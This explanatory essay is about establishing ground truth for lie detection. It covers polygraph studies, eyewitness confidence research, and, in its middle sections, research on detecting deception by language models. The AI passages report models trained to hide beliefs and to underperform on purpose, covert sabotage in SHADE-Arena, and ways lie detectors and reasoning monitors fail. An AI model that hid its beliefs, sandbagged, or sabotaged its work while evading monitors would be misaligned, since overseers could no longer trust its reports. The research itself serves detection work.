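Iacono argues that testing volunteers on a pretend crime makes the comparison question test look better than it is. An innocent volunteer may be more disturbed by prying questions about past misdeeds than by questions about a theft that has no real consequences, and examiners score that pattern as truthful. A real suspect has more to fear from the accusation. Guilty volunteers also take the test right after the pretend crime, whereas a real culprit may have denied the charge so often that the questions no longer provoke much reaction.

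Low stakes could also make the test look worse than it is, since a guilty volunteer has little reason to fear detection. The National Research Council concluded that theory did not clearly show which possibility was right. Only one of the specific-incident laboratory studies it reviewed had stakes that mattered to participants' lives outside the polygraph room, and that study was too small to be useful.

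Field studies use polygraph charts from real investigations, so the fear is real, but researchers have to establish who was guilty. They usually rely on a confession from the person tested or someone else. Sometimes they have physical evidence, or the police discover that no crime took place, as when missing property turns up.

Confessions can be false. The Center for Inquiry (2005), an American organisation that promotes scientific scepticism, points out that some people trusted the polygraph so much that they doubted their own memories and assumed they must be guilty. A researcher who accepts such a confession will record the polygraph's mistake as a success. Honts and colleagues, who defend the test, also warn that neither police officers nor polygraph examiners can tell true confessions from false ones.

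The two kinds of study have very different weaknesses, but their agreement on a figure is a reason to trust it only if those weaknesses push the figure in opposite directions. The National Research Council thought both kinds probably overstate how well the polygraph works in ordinary use. It compared them with early trials of medical tests, which usually involve clear-cut cases and expert technicians. Those tests rarely perform as well once ordinary clinics adopt them.

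### What the accuracy figures measure

The two most cited summaries of polygraph accuracy use different measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

| Summary | Studies | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, laboratory | 52 datasets, 3,099 tests | Median AUC | 0.86 |
| National Research Council, field | 7 datasets, 582 tests | Median AUC | 0.89 |
| Honts and colleagues, all studies | 135 datasets | Average correlation | 0.69 |
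| Honts and colleagues, laboratory | 85 datasets | Average correlation | 0.64 |
| Honts and colleagues, field | 50 datasets | Average correlation | 0.76 |

An AUC of 0.86 means that a liar's chart has an 86% chance of looking more deceptive than a truth-teller's, not that 86% of verdicts are correct. The middle half of the laboratory results ranged from 0.81 to 0.91.

Accuracy varied widely around the median. Among studies whose cutoff wrongly flagged about 10 percent of truthful people, the hit rate ranged from 43 to 100 percent. Some of this variation is due to chance, because the typical laboratory dataset had only 48 people, but the National Research Council found the differences too large for chance alone and had little success in explaining them. The comparison question test had a median AUC of 0.85 and the concealed information test 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant.

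Honts and colleagues couldn't use three of their 138 datasets for this calculation because those three included only guilty people. Their measure is the correlation between a person's actual guilt or innocence and the test's verdict. They code guilty as −1 and innocent as 1, and they code verdicts of deceptive, inconclusive and truthful as −1, 0 and 1. An inconclusive result therefore lowers the correlation, but by less than an error does.

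Suppose an examiner tests 100 guilty and 100 innocent people, and in each group gets 75 right and 11 wrong, with 14 inconclusive. The correlation is (0.75 − 0.11) / √(0.75 + 0.11), or about 0.69, the same as the overall result. If we leave out the inconclusive tests, 87 percent of the verdicts are correct. An effect size of 0.69 therefore means much better performance than 69 percent accuracy.

Honts and colleagues convert their 0.69 to an AUC of 0.91, which they regard as close to the National Research Council's result. The conversion assumes that scores follow an idealised bell curve. They also included studies that earlier reviewers had considered substandard, to see whether features such as the choice of volunteers affected accuracy. They expected these studies to make their estimate conservative.

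The polygraph profession relies on such studies. For tests intended as evidence, the American Polygraph Association (2011) requires its members to use techniques with an average accuracy of at least 90 percent and no more than 20 percent of results inconclusive.

The 2003 report found that the polygraph test does better than chance, but that its scientific basis was weak and its error rate unknown. In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), William Iacono and the psychologist Gershon Ben-Shakhar object that polygraph supporters have misrepresented the report as endorsing claims of 90 percent accuracy. After reviewing 15 years of further research, they concluded that research quality had changed little and that the report's findings still stood.

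The AUC of 0.86 describes the people in the studies, so the error rate among everyone else the police test can still be unknown. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the people police test resemble the study participants.

Honts and colleagues argue that real fear does not ruin the test, because if it did, accuracy should fall as the stakes rise. In their data, the correlation instead rises from 0.61 in studies where nothing depended on the result to 0.65 where participants could win something and 0.76 where the consequences were real.

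The studies with real consequences are almost the same set as the field studies, nearly all of which rely on confessions. Real stakes may have improved the test, or the confessions may have inflated the score. Comparing only the experiments would avoid this problem, but they showed no statistically significant difference between no reward and some reward.

Combining more studies doesn't remove a bias they share. Honts and colleagues found no sign that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, but their check can't detect a flaw common to all the field studies. They describe the methods of those studies as "surprisingly and disturbingly invariant".

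### How confessions hide the mistakes

Examiners normally interrogate only the people who fail the test, so a guilty person who passes goes home without confessing. An innocent person who fails usually has nothing to confess. A study that includes only cases confirmed by confession therefore usually leaves out both kinds of error.

Iacono and Ben-Shakhar used a thought experiment to show that this could make a worthless test look highly accurate. In a simple version, the police investigate 80 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect. Their lie detector is a coin flip, and heads means the suspect fails. They test the two suspects in random order and stop as soon as one fails. Every guilty person who fails confesses, which also clears the other suspect, and nobody else confesses.

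| What happens | Crimes | Correct results confirmed | Mistakes, never discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspect goes first and fails | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Guilty suspect passes, then innocent suspect fails | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Guilty suspect passes, then innocent suspect passes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Innocent suspect goes first and fails | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Innocent suspect passes, then guilty suspect fails | 10 | 20 | 0 |
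| Innocent suspect passes, then guilty suspect passes | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The police toss the coin 120 times, and it is right 60 times, as expected. But a researcher who studies only the cases with confessions will find 30 guilty people who failed and 10 innocent people who passed. All 40 results are correct, so the coin appears to be 100 percent accurate.

Field researchers usually have a second examiner score the charts without knowing anything about the case. This keeps the original examiner's impressions of the suspect from affecting the score, but it doesn't solve the selection problem, because polygraph scorers agree closely. Iacono cites a correlation of 0.93 between the original and blind scores of 267 charts. If the original verdict was right in every selected case, the second examiner will nearly always be right too.

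The same selection affects what examiners learn from experience. Confessions confirm many of their "deceptive" verdicts, and examiners almost never see one refuted. As Iacono wrote in 1991, a typical examiner will build up "a personal record of almost unblemished accuracy".

In *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?*, Krapohl, Shull and Ryan dispute part of this account. They write that investigators and prosecutors in the United States usually decide whom to test and don't necessarily stop testing after the first person fails, because a crime may have several culprits.

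If the police in the example tested both suspects every time, 40 guilty suspects would fail and confess. Of the 40 innocent suspects in the same cases, 20 would pass and 20 would fail. The coin would appear to be 75 percent accurate overall, 100 percent for the guilty and 50 percent for the innocent. Testing both suspects therefore reveals the mistakes about innocent people, at least in the crimes the police solve, but not the guilty people who passed.

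Krapohl and colleagues, who all had links to US government polygraph programmes, also tested the argument on 238 guilty people in US Army criminal files. 177 had confessed, and other evidence, such as a urine test or a surveillance tape, established the guilt of the remaining 61. If confessions select the charts on which deception is most obvious, the scores of those who confessed should indicate deception more strongly. A computer scored all the charts, and there was no significant difference between the two groups.

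This is the best evidence against a large bias among guilty suspects, because the 61 cases did not depend on a confession. It would be stronger if investigators had looked equally hard for evidence against people who passed. Krapohl and colleagues say the army ran the polygraph and the rest of the investigation at the same time, which makes the evidence somewhat more independent of the test. But only 16 innocent people met their standards. When they counted inconclusive results as errors, the test did not do significantly better than chance on those 16.

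Earlier comparisons are less informative. In a study of US Secret Service cases, David Raskin and colleagues found that people who confessed had scores that indicated deception about 20 percent more strongly than those of people whose guilt was unconfirmed. The second group's scores were still well past the cutoff, so the difference had little practical effect. But the examiners had already judged everyone in that group deceptive, so it could not have included a guilty person who passed the test.

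Christopher Patrick and Iacono searched Canadian police files from Vancouver for cases where a polygraph test had produced no confession but the police later solved the crime. Blind scoring was right for only 57 percent of the innocent suspects. It was right for 98 percent of the guilty ones, according to Krapohl and colleagues, but Iacono thinks accuracy for the guilty can't be estimated from these files. The police had generally stopped investigating once someone failed the test, so new evidence rarely came to light.

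Charles Honts replied that some of the mistakes about innocent people might not have been mistakes. One suspect failed a test that asked whether he had stolen a diamond ring. He then said his brother had stolen it and he had only sold it. Patrick and Iacono counted the result as a false positive because he had truthfully denied the theft. Honts thought the test had picked up a real intention to deceive. If the test is meant to detect lying in answer to the question, Patrick and Iacono were right, but an investigator who wants to know who was involved might count the result as a success. Honts also repeated part of the study on a smaller set of cases and found much better accuracy for innocent people.

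### Doing without confessions

In paired testing, examiners test two people who contradict each other so directly that one of them must be lying. Researchers can then estimate the test's accuracy without knowing which one. Suppose the test is right 80 percent of the time for liars and truth-tellers alike, and each result is independent of the other. One person will pass and the other fail if both results are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so this should happen in 68 percent of pairs. If coin flips decided the results, it would happen in 50 percent. A researcher who observes 68 percent can infer that the test is 80 percent accurate, assuming it is better than chance.

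Honts and colleagues found two field studies that used paired testing, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.80. The unweighted average for field studies was 0.71, so there is no sign from the paired studies that confessions had inflated the correlations in the others.

The method depends on the two results being independent. An examiner who knows that only one of the two people can be lying, and has just failed the first, may expect the second to pass. In the extreme case, the examiner tosses a coin for the first person and gives the second the opposite verdict. Every pair then has one pass and one failure, and the coin again appears perfect. Paired testing is therefore convincing only if separate examiners test the two people, or if the result of one test doesn't influence the questioning or scoring of the other.

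David Lykken proposed a more direct solution. The FBI would give polygraph tests as usual but set the results aside and not interrogate anyone because of them. Later, a panel would judge from all the other evidence who had been guilty, and researchers would compare its conclusions with blind scores of the charts. This would make the ground truth independent of the test, but it would be available only for cases that the other evidence could solve. Krapohl and colleagues thought the FBI was unlikely to ignore one of its investigative tools when it had serious crimes to solve.

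### Knowing that a language model is lying

To lie, a language model must say something it believes to be false. A researcher can instruct a model to lie, ask it for the capital of France and see whether it gives the wrong answer, which seems to make models much easier to study. But neither the instruction nor the wrong answer proves what the model believes.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus mainly on *strategic deception*, a narrower category than lying, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

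One difficulty is telling deliberate deception from a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to believe, falsely, that it needs to go out, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. A good test would be whether it changes tactics when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, without aiming to mislead her.

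Even a deliberately wrong answer may not be deceptive. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to make a biological weapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. Researchers had treated wrong answers as lies if the model normally answered correctly. But Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal this. Smith and colleagues suggest that it was seeking a compromise between refusing and obeying the instruction to give one letter, although it may also have been trying to deceive the user and been unable to avoid revealing it.

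Role-play presents the same problem as a mock crime, because the participant may know that nothing is at stake. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used test of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and must decide whether to tell the US president about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and racing adrenaline before assuring the president that all was well. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it rarely gave this answer for prompts from real users.

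A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, whereas with the MASK characters, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, "I am Qwen" was a mistake, not a lie. A detector that did not flag the statement would be right, but the researcher would record a miss.

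These problems affect a large share of the examples in some datasets. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models questions neutrally and then again under pressure, such as from a user who held the wrong opinion. They initially identified lies by signals such as a change of answer. When they had GPT-5 review the cases with full information, about 25 percent of the labels changed. Some models had apparently changed their answers at random, and the original method had counted every change towards the user's opinion as dishonest flattery.

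Hopkins and colleagues then trained models to detect lies, using the revised labels. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. They suspect that the detectors had learned the surface features of each situation. If the labels also mistake a change of role for a lie, a detector can learn the same mistake and score well when tested on labels with the same error. Copying the ground truth from the detector carries the same danger, because in both cases the detector and the labels share errors that the test can't reveal.

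Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from several models, in 2025. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, its main finding is that existing detectors systematically fail on some kinds of lie, especially when the conversation's text doesn't reveal the lie. In their own experiments on the dataset, Goyal and colleagues found that giving a detector access to more of a model's layers did not always help it detect unfamiliar kinds of lie.

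A low score on Liars' Bench is hard to interpret if the labels are uncertain. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a model check the answers marked as correct in the part of the dataset with dangerous questions. The model disagreed with the marked answer in 34 percent of the examples labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled as honest. If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect detector would appear to catch only 66 percent of the lies and clear only 87 percent of the honest answers. But a label can be right even when the marked answer is wrong, because a model that contradicts its own mistaken belief is still lying.

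### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney, Africa and Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, wanted lies with more reliable labels. They began with an ordinary test, instructing 31 models to lie or be honest about trivia questions. They used about 5,000 examples in all, drawn only from questions that a model had answered correctly without such an instruction.

They also produced 13 models trained to conceal something. Researchers call such models *model organisms*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. One treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions in English but answers properly in other languages. Cooney and colleagues trained two versions of the Qwen model to keep each of seven kinds of secret, but dropped one of the 14 resulting models because it did not lie consistently enough.

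These are reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer. When someone asks the first model about the user's gender, it writes in its reasoning that the user is a woman and that it should deny knowing this, then answers that it has no such information. Cooney and colleagues discarded any lie where the written reasoning did not clearly show the model's belief.

Because the training had included written reasoning, a model might have learned to recite the belief without holding it. Cooney and colleagues therefore gave some of the models new tasks where the belief would matter but nobody mentioned it. For example, they asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery. The translation needed either masculine or feminine forms, and the model chose the feminine ones. Models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60 percent of such cases with one version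 of Qwen and 78 percent with the other. On 94 percent of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The first two are probes. One was trained on instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other reads the model's activations while the model answers "Did you lie?" The third detector looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions asked after a statement. The fourth is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's written reasoning and judges whether it lied.

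They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the median results for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
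| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models when the lies were prompted. The results for trained lies were much worse, though the AUCs fell less than the balanced accuracies. Cooney and colleagues had set each detector's cutoff to flag only 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The first probe's readings still partly separated trained lies from honest answers, but its cutoff was evidently in the wrong place to use the difference.

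To test whether the training caused the low scores, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model written instructions to keep the same secret about gender. The first probe and the unrelated questions again did no better than chance, at 0.50 and 0.51, so this kind of lie was enough to make them fail, even without the training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, so its lower score on the trained models is probably due to the training.

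### Why the circle favours one detector

The fourth detector, which reads the model's reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models, but the way Cooney and colleagues chose the lies gave it an advantage. To show that a model was lying, they first had to show that it believed the opposite of what it said. This is already a form of lie detection, so a test can include only lies that some other method has detected. Cooney and colleagues detected them by reading the model's reasoning, as the fourth detector does.

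Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its reasoning reveals its actual belief for 60 of them. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 57 of those 60 and none of the other 40, while a probe catches half of each group. Across all 100 lies, the judge catches 57 percent and the probe 50 percent. If the researchers discard the 40 lies they can't verify, they also discard 20 that the probe caught and the judge missed. The judge's hit rate then rises to 95 percent, while the probe's stays at 50 percent.

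This resembles the selection of polygraph cases by confession. Cooney and colleagues recognise the problem and say that it partly explains the judge's result. The other three detectors did not read the reasoning, so the selection did not favour them as directly. Their scores may still be too high if beliefs that are easy to detect by one method tend to be easy to detect by others. The scores could also be too low if some models wrote down a belief they did not hold.

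The judge also needs written reasoning. In the test with prompted lies, it scored between 0.95 and 0.99 on many of the newer reasoning models, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.60 on Gemma 3 27B, which do not normally reason in writing before they answer. The unrelated questions scored 0.84 and 0.78 on those two models. Smith and colleagues had warned that future models might deceive without writing down their intentions, and that a test based on written reasoning would label such deception as honest.

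A model's confession is no better as ground truth. Cooney and colleagues questioned the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations. It falsely confessed in reply to 31 of 160 questions, and the two Qwen models did so in reply to one and four questions. Many earlier studies used models built on Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues also found limited evidence that most existing models trained to deceive held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

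One way to reduce the circularity is to verify a belief with evidence the detector has no access to. The French translation does this for a probe that reads only the model's denial. Smith and colleagues consider actions that contradict a speaker's words the most convincing evidence of an intention to deceive, and they suggest studying models that write software or carry out other tasks. But such evidence can confirm only the beliefs that affect what a model does.

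Another way is to choose a target property that leaves a record. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports results on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which a model may secretly commit sabotage alongside its assigned work. For the largest models, most probes had AUCs above 0.90. Researchers can check for sabotage by looking at what the model did, without determining what it believed. This makes the scores easier to trust, but they measure how well the probes detect sabotage, which a model can commit without lying.

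Another test in the same work examined false statements by Chinese models. Its ground truth came from a second language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which estimated how likely each response was to contain a falsehood. This is practical when the judge can check the facts. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest, points out that future lies may be about how a model weighed evidence in new research, and that it is unclear how a judge weaker than the model could label them.

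## Confidence and manner as signs of truth

When people can't check a statement, they often judge it by how sure the speaker seems. Jurors do this with eyewitnesses, and users do it with chatbots. They are using confidence as a proxy for accuracy. Testing for accuracy is different from testing for lies, because an honest witness can be certain and wrong.

Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the speaker is right. In an example from Wixted and Wells (2017), *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, witnesses who say they are 60 percent sure are right 60 percent of the time, and those who say 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time.

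How well confidence indicates accuracy depends on when and how someone asks about it. Suppose 200 witnesses have each picked the police's suspect out of a line-up, and 155 of them are right. An officer could immediately ask how sure they are, or could first say, "Good, you identified the suspect." Hearing this makes half of the unsure witnesses who were right feel certain, and three quarters of those who were wrong.

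| | Asked immediately | Asked after praise |
|---|---|---|
| Certain witnesses | 100 | 160 |
| Share of them who are right | 95% | 78% |
| Unsure witnesses | 100 | 40 |
| Share of them who are right | 60% | 75% |
| All witnesses who are right | 155 of 200 | 155 of 200 |

The praise did not change whom any witness picked, but afterward their certainty barely distinguished correct witnesses from mistaken ones. Its AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

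Good calibration alone would not solve the problem. If all 200 witnesses said they were 77.5 percent sure, they would be perfectly calibrated as a group, but their confidence would not indicate which of them were right.

### Why psychologists changed their minds

Early studies of eyewitnesses found correlations of only about 0 to 0.20 between confidence and accuracy. American courts took notice of this research, and in 2005 the Georgia Supreme Court advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they could consider how certain a witness was.

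Wixted and Wells argue that the correlation was the wrong statistic. Suppose half the witnesses say they are 60 percent sure, half say 80 percent, and both groups are perfectly calibrated. The correlation between confidence and accuracy is then only 0.22, because the two levels of confidence are close together. In a 2006 experiment by Neil Brewer and Gary Wells, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.36. Yet accuracy was 27 percent among witnesses who were 0 to 20 percent confident and 85 percent among those who were 90 to 100 percent confident.

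Even these figures don't quite measure what a juror needs to know, which is how often a witness who picks the *suspect* is right. A typical American photo line-up contains one suspect and five *fillers*, people whom the police know to be innocent. If a witness picks a filler, the police know it is a mistake and nobody goes on trial because of it.

Wixted and Wells recalculated the results of earlier experiments. In 15 studies with comparable confidence scales, suspect identifications made with low confidence were right 63.7 percent of the time on average, and those made with high confidence 97.1 percent of the time. The high-confidence figure ranged only from 94.2 to 99.7 percent. In most such experiments, half the line-ups contained the culprit, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

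These figures apply to line-ups that meet what Wixted and Wells call "pristine" conditions:

- The line-up contains only one suspect.
- The suspect does not stand out from the fillers.
- The officer warns the witness that the offender may not be there.
- The officer does not know which person is the suspect.
- The officer records the witness's confidence at the time of the identification.

In theory, confidence should indicate accuracy under these conditions because witnesses base it on how strongly they recognize a face, and a culprit's face is more likely to match their memory closely. In an illustration by Wixted and Wells, 37 percent of culprits' faces match well enough for a high-confidence identification, compared with 2 percent of innocent people's faces. If both kinds of face are equally common, 37 out of 39 high-confidence identifications are right, or 95 percent. A weaker match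 leads to a low-confidence identification for 13 percent of culprits and 9 percent of innocent people, so only 59 percent of those identifications are right.

Confidence is therefore a proxy for the strength of the match. The theory also predicts confident mistakes whenever something strengthens the match for an innocent face or raises confidence without affecting the match.

An unfair line-up can make a witness's confidence a less reliable sign of accuracy. In one experiment, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the line-up had the same feature, high-confidence identifications were right about 66 percent of the time. When everyone had it, or the researchers covered it up, the figure was about 86 percent. Wixted and Wells had no explanation for why even the fair line-ups produced lower accuracy than those in other studies.

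The 97.1 percent average also depends partly on the assumption that the line-ups were fair. When an experimental line-up leaves out the culprit, it contains no actual suspect, so the researchers usually estimated how often an innocent suspect would be picked by dividing the number of mistaken picks by the number of faces. Suppose witnesses confidently pick the culprit 100 times from line-ups that include him, and confidently pick someone 18 times from an equal number of six-person line-ups that don't. Those 18 picks count as 3 picks of an innocent suspect, so the accuracy is 97 percent. If the innocent suspect looked so much like the culprit that witnesses picked him all 18 times, the accuracy would be 85 percent.

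Such resemblances are not always a coincidence. Police suspected Michael McAlister of a sexual assault because he resembled a sketch made with the victim's help, and he spent 29 years in prison for the crime, which he did not commit. When a sketch leads police to a suspect, Wixted and Wells recommend choosing fillers who also resemble the sketch.

Accuracy also depends on the base rate, here the share of line-ups that contain the culprit. In one experiment, if that share were 35 percent, high-confidence identifications would still be right about 90 percent of the time, compared with only 63 percent for low-confidence ones.

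### Robbery witnesses in Houston

Real witnesses may be frightened, and their mistakes matter more than those of a student watching a video. In 2013 the Houston Police Department's robbery division showed 348 photo line-ups to witnesses who did not know the suspect. The officers showing the photographs did not know who the suspect was, and they recorded each witness's confidence on a three-point scale. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025) gives the full counts. I combine the counts for line-ups that showed the faces together with those for line-ups that showed them one at a time.

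| Confidence | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler |
|---|---|---|
| High | 71 | 17 |
| Medium | 28 | 33 |
| Low | 15 | 54 |

In the other 130 line-ups, the witness picked nobody.

Nobody knows which suspects were guilty, but the fillers provide a check, much as the wrong options do in the concealed information test. Witnesses choosing at random would pick a filler five times as often as the suspect. Witnesses with low confidence came fairly close to this ratio, while confident witnesses picked the suspect about four times as often as a filler. If witnesses are no more likely to pick an innocent suspect than any one filler, about 3 confident picks of innocent suspects would be expected alongside the 17 confident filler picks, and about 96 percent of the confident suspect identifications would be right. A statistical model of memory gave a similar estimate of about 97 percent for high confidence,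 and 50 percent for low confidence.

The calculation again depends on the line-ups being fair. The researchers gave 49 people the witnesses' descriptions of the culprits and asked them to find the suspects in 30 of the line-ups. These people picked the suspect 18 percent of the time, close to the 17 percent expected by chance. But this test would not detect unfairness if a suspect resembled the culprit in ways the description left out, as might happen when the police had found the suspect from a security-camera picture. Wixted and Mickes report that further modelling of the data provides evidence against unfair line-ups having distorted the estimates.

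They also compared Houston with a laboratory study of 6,230 people, where the culprit's identity was known. Based on the counts for those who saw all the faces together, high-confidence identifications of the suspect were right about 98 percent of the time and low-confidence ones about 80 percent. The participants had seen the culprit from simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. At longer distances, far fewer people were highly confident, but those few were still usually right. Wixted and Mickes say it is unresolved whether this holds under extremely poor conditions.

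The model also estimated that 65 percent of the suspects in the Houston line-ups were innocent. If so, a hesitant identification there was weak evidence of guilt.

### What wrongly convicted people's accusers first said

DNA tests have overturned hundreds of American convictions, many of which relied on a mistaken eyewitness who was certain in court. If those witnesses had also been certain at the first line-up, there would be much less reason to trust a witness's initial confidence.

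In a well-known example, Jennifer Thompson studied the photographs for almost five minutes before identifying Ronald Cotton with the words "I think this is the guy." By the trial in 1985 she was confident, and Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Wixted and Wells argue that the court should have relied on her first, hesitant statement. They cite a study by the law professor Brandon Garrett and write that most witnesses in such cases initially had low confidence.

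Garrett disputes how some psychologists have used his results. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, explain that he obtained trial records for 161 cases of mistaken identification. In 34 of them, witnesses testified that they had initially been uncertain. In 64, they had first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15 they had said they never saw the culprit's face. Some cases had more than one of these problems, and 91 of the 161 had at least one.

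The records do not show whether the witnesses in the other 70 cases were confident from the start or whether nobody asked them about it at trial. Only four of the 161 cases had a recording of the entire identification procedure. Even the 34 witnesses who admitted uncertainty were recalling it later, and memories of past confidence are unreliable. The records therefore support the claim that many of these mistakes came with an early warning, but not that all of them did.

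A larger study has since found some witnesses who were confident when they first identified the wrong person. According to BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, Wixted's team examined more than 900 exonerations in 2025 and found reports of a witness's first identification in 208. Eighteen of these witnesses had been confident, while the other 190 had hesitated, picked a filler or said that the suspect wasn't there.

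Confident witnesses made 18 of the documented mistakes, or about 9 percent. This is not the error rate of confident witnesses, which is unknown because nobody counts how many confident identifications are made. The 18 mistakes might have occurred among 200 such identifications or among 20,000. Cases with a hesitant first identification may also be easier to overturn, which would make confident mistakes look rarer than they are. Selecting polygraph cases by confession creates a similar problem.

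### How praise creates certainty

In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield showed that a brief comment can make a mistaken witness more certain. Wells, Olson and Charman describe the design in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*. Participants tried to pick a culprit from a line-up that did not contain him, so every identification was wrong. The experimenters told some of them, "Good, you identified the suspect." They told others that the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing. They then asked all the participants how certain they had been at the time of the identification.

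The participants who received praise remembered having been more certain, although the praise could not have affected how sure they felt before hearing it. They also remembered having a better view and paying more attention.

Smalarz (2015), in *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements*, reports that 29 percent of mistaken witnesses who were told they were right said they had been at least 80 percent confident, compared with 6 percent of those who received no feedback. Steblay, Wells and Douglass (2014), in *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later*, combined experiments with about 7,000 participants. The average effect on reported certainty was 0.98 standard deviations, according to the slides *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables*. If confidence follows a bell curve, the average witness who is told they were right then reports more certainty than about 84 percent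 of those who aren't. The effect on willingness to testify was equally large.

Praise also makes correct witnesses more confident, but by less, so it narrows the gap in confidence between correct and mistaken witnesses.

Wells and Bradfield proposed that people form only a weak memory of how sure they felt. When someone asks later, they infer the answer from what they now know. If they picked the right man, they reason, they must have been sure and must have had a good view. Participants who spent three minutes privately thinking about their confidence and their view *before* hearing the praise were largely immune to it, which supports this proposal. But in a study of 253 mistaken witnesses, Wells and colleagues found that a 48-hour delay before the praise or before the questions did not change the praise's effect.

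Witnesses can't reliably correct for the influence of feedback themselves. In the 1998 experiments, those who said it had not affected their answers were just as affected as those who thought it had. Thompson later wrote in the *New York Times* that she had been "completely confident" when she first picked out Cotton's photograph.

The influence can also be unintentional. In another experiment, the people running the line-up followed a script, but some of them believed they knew who the culprit was. Witnesses who picked that person said they were much more confident. All the people running the line-ups thought they had given no feedback, and 95 percent of the witnesses thought they had received none. An officer who doesn't know who the suspect is can't give this kind of signal, which is one reason for the rule that such an officer should run the line-up.

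Feedback affects witnesses to real crimes too. Wright and Skagerberg questioned 134 witnesses at a British identification suite before and after they learned whether they had picked the suspect (*Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*, 2007). Before they learned this, several of their answers distinguished those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked a filler.

### Does confidence help when conditions are poor?

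Most police forces do not meet all the pristine conditions. Loftus and Greenspan (2017), in *If I'm Certain, Is It True?*, welcomed Wixted and Wells's conclusion but used a 2011 survey of 619 American police agencies to check how often it would apply. About 84 percent warned witnesses that the culprit might not be in the photo line-up, and 69 percent allowed only one suspect. But only about 31 percent of photo line-ups were run by an officer who did not know who the suspect was, so at most about 31 percent could have met all the conditions. Several states have since introduced reforms. Loftus and Greenspan also ask what to conclude when a line-up meets only two or three of the conditions.

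Berkowitz and colleagues point out that a witness's memory may be contaminated before the first line-up. They imagine a shop assistant who is punched by a customer, later sees a man's mugshot in a newspaper, decides that this man was the attacker, and confidently picks him out of a line-up. The line-up could follow every rule and still measure whether the witness recognises the newspaper photograph. In 321 of 703 exonerations involving mistaken witnesses, the police had first suspected the person because of an eyewitness's memory, such as a chance sighting in the street. In such cases, a later identification by the same witness is not independent evidence.

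Confidence is also a less reliable sign of accuracy in some witnesses than in others. In one study cited by Berkowitz and colleagues, people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60 percent of the time when they were 100 percent confident, though their confidence may have been sincere.

Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, worry about the opposite mistake of concluding that confidence is informative only when conditions are pristine. In the unfair line-ups that Wixted and Wells examined, confident witnesses were still right more often than hesitant ones, although less often than in fair line-ups. Some departures from pristine conditions may do little harm. In one experiment, 93 percent of suspect identifications were right whether or not witnesses were told that the culprit might be absent. In another, an officer steered witnesses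 towards the suspect, and those who picked an innocent person as a result were less confident.

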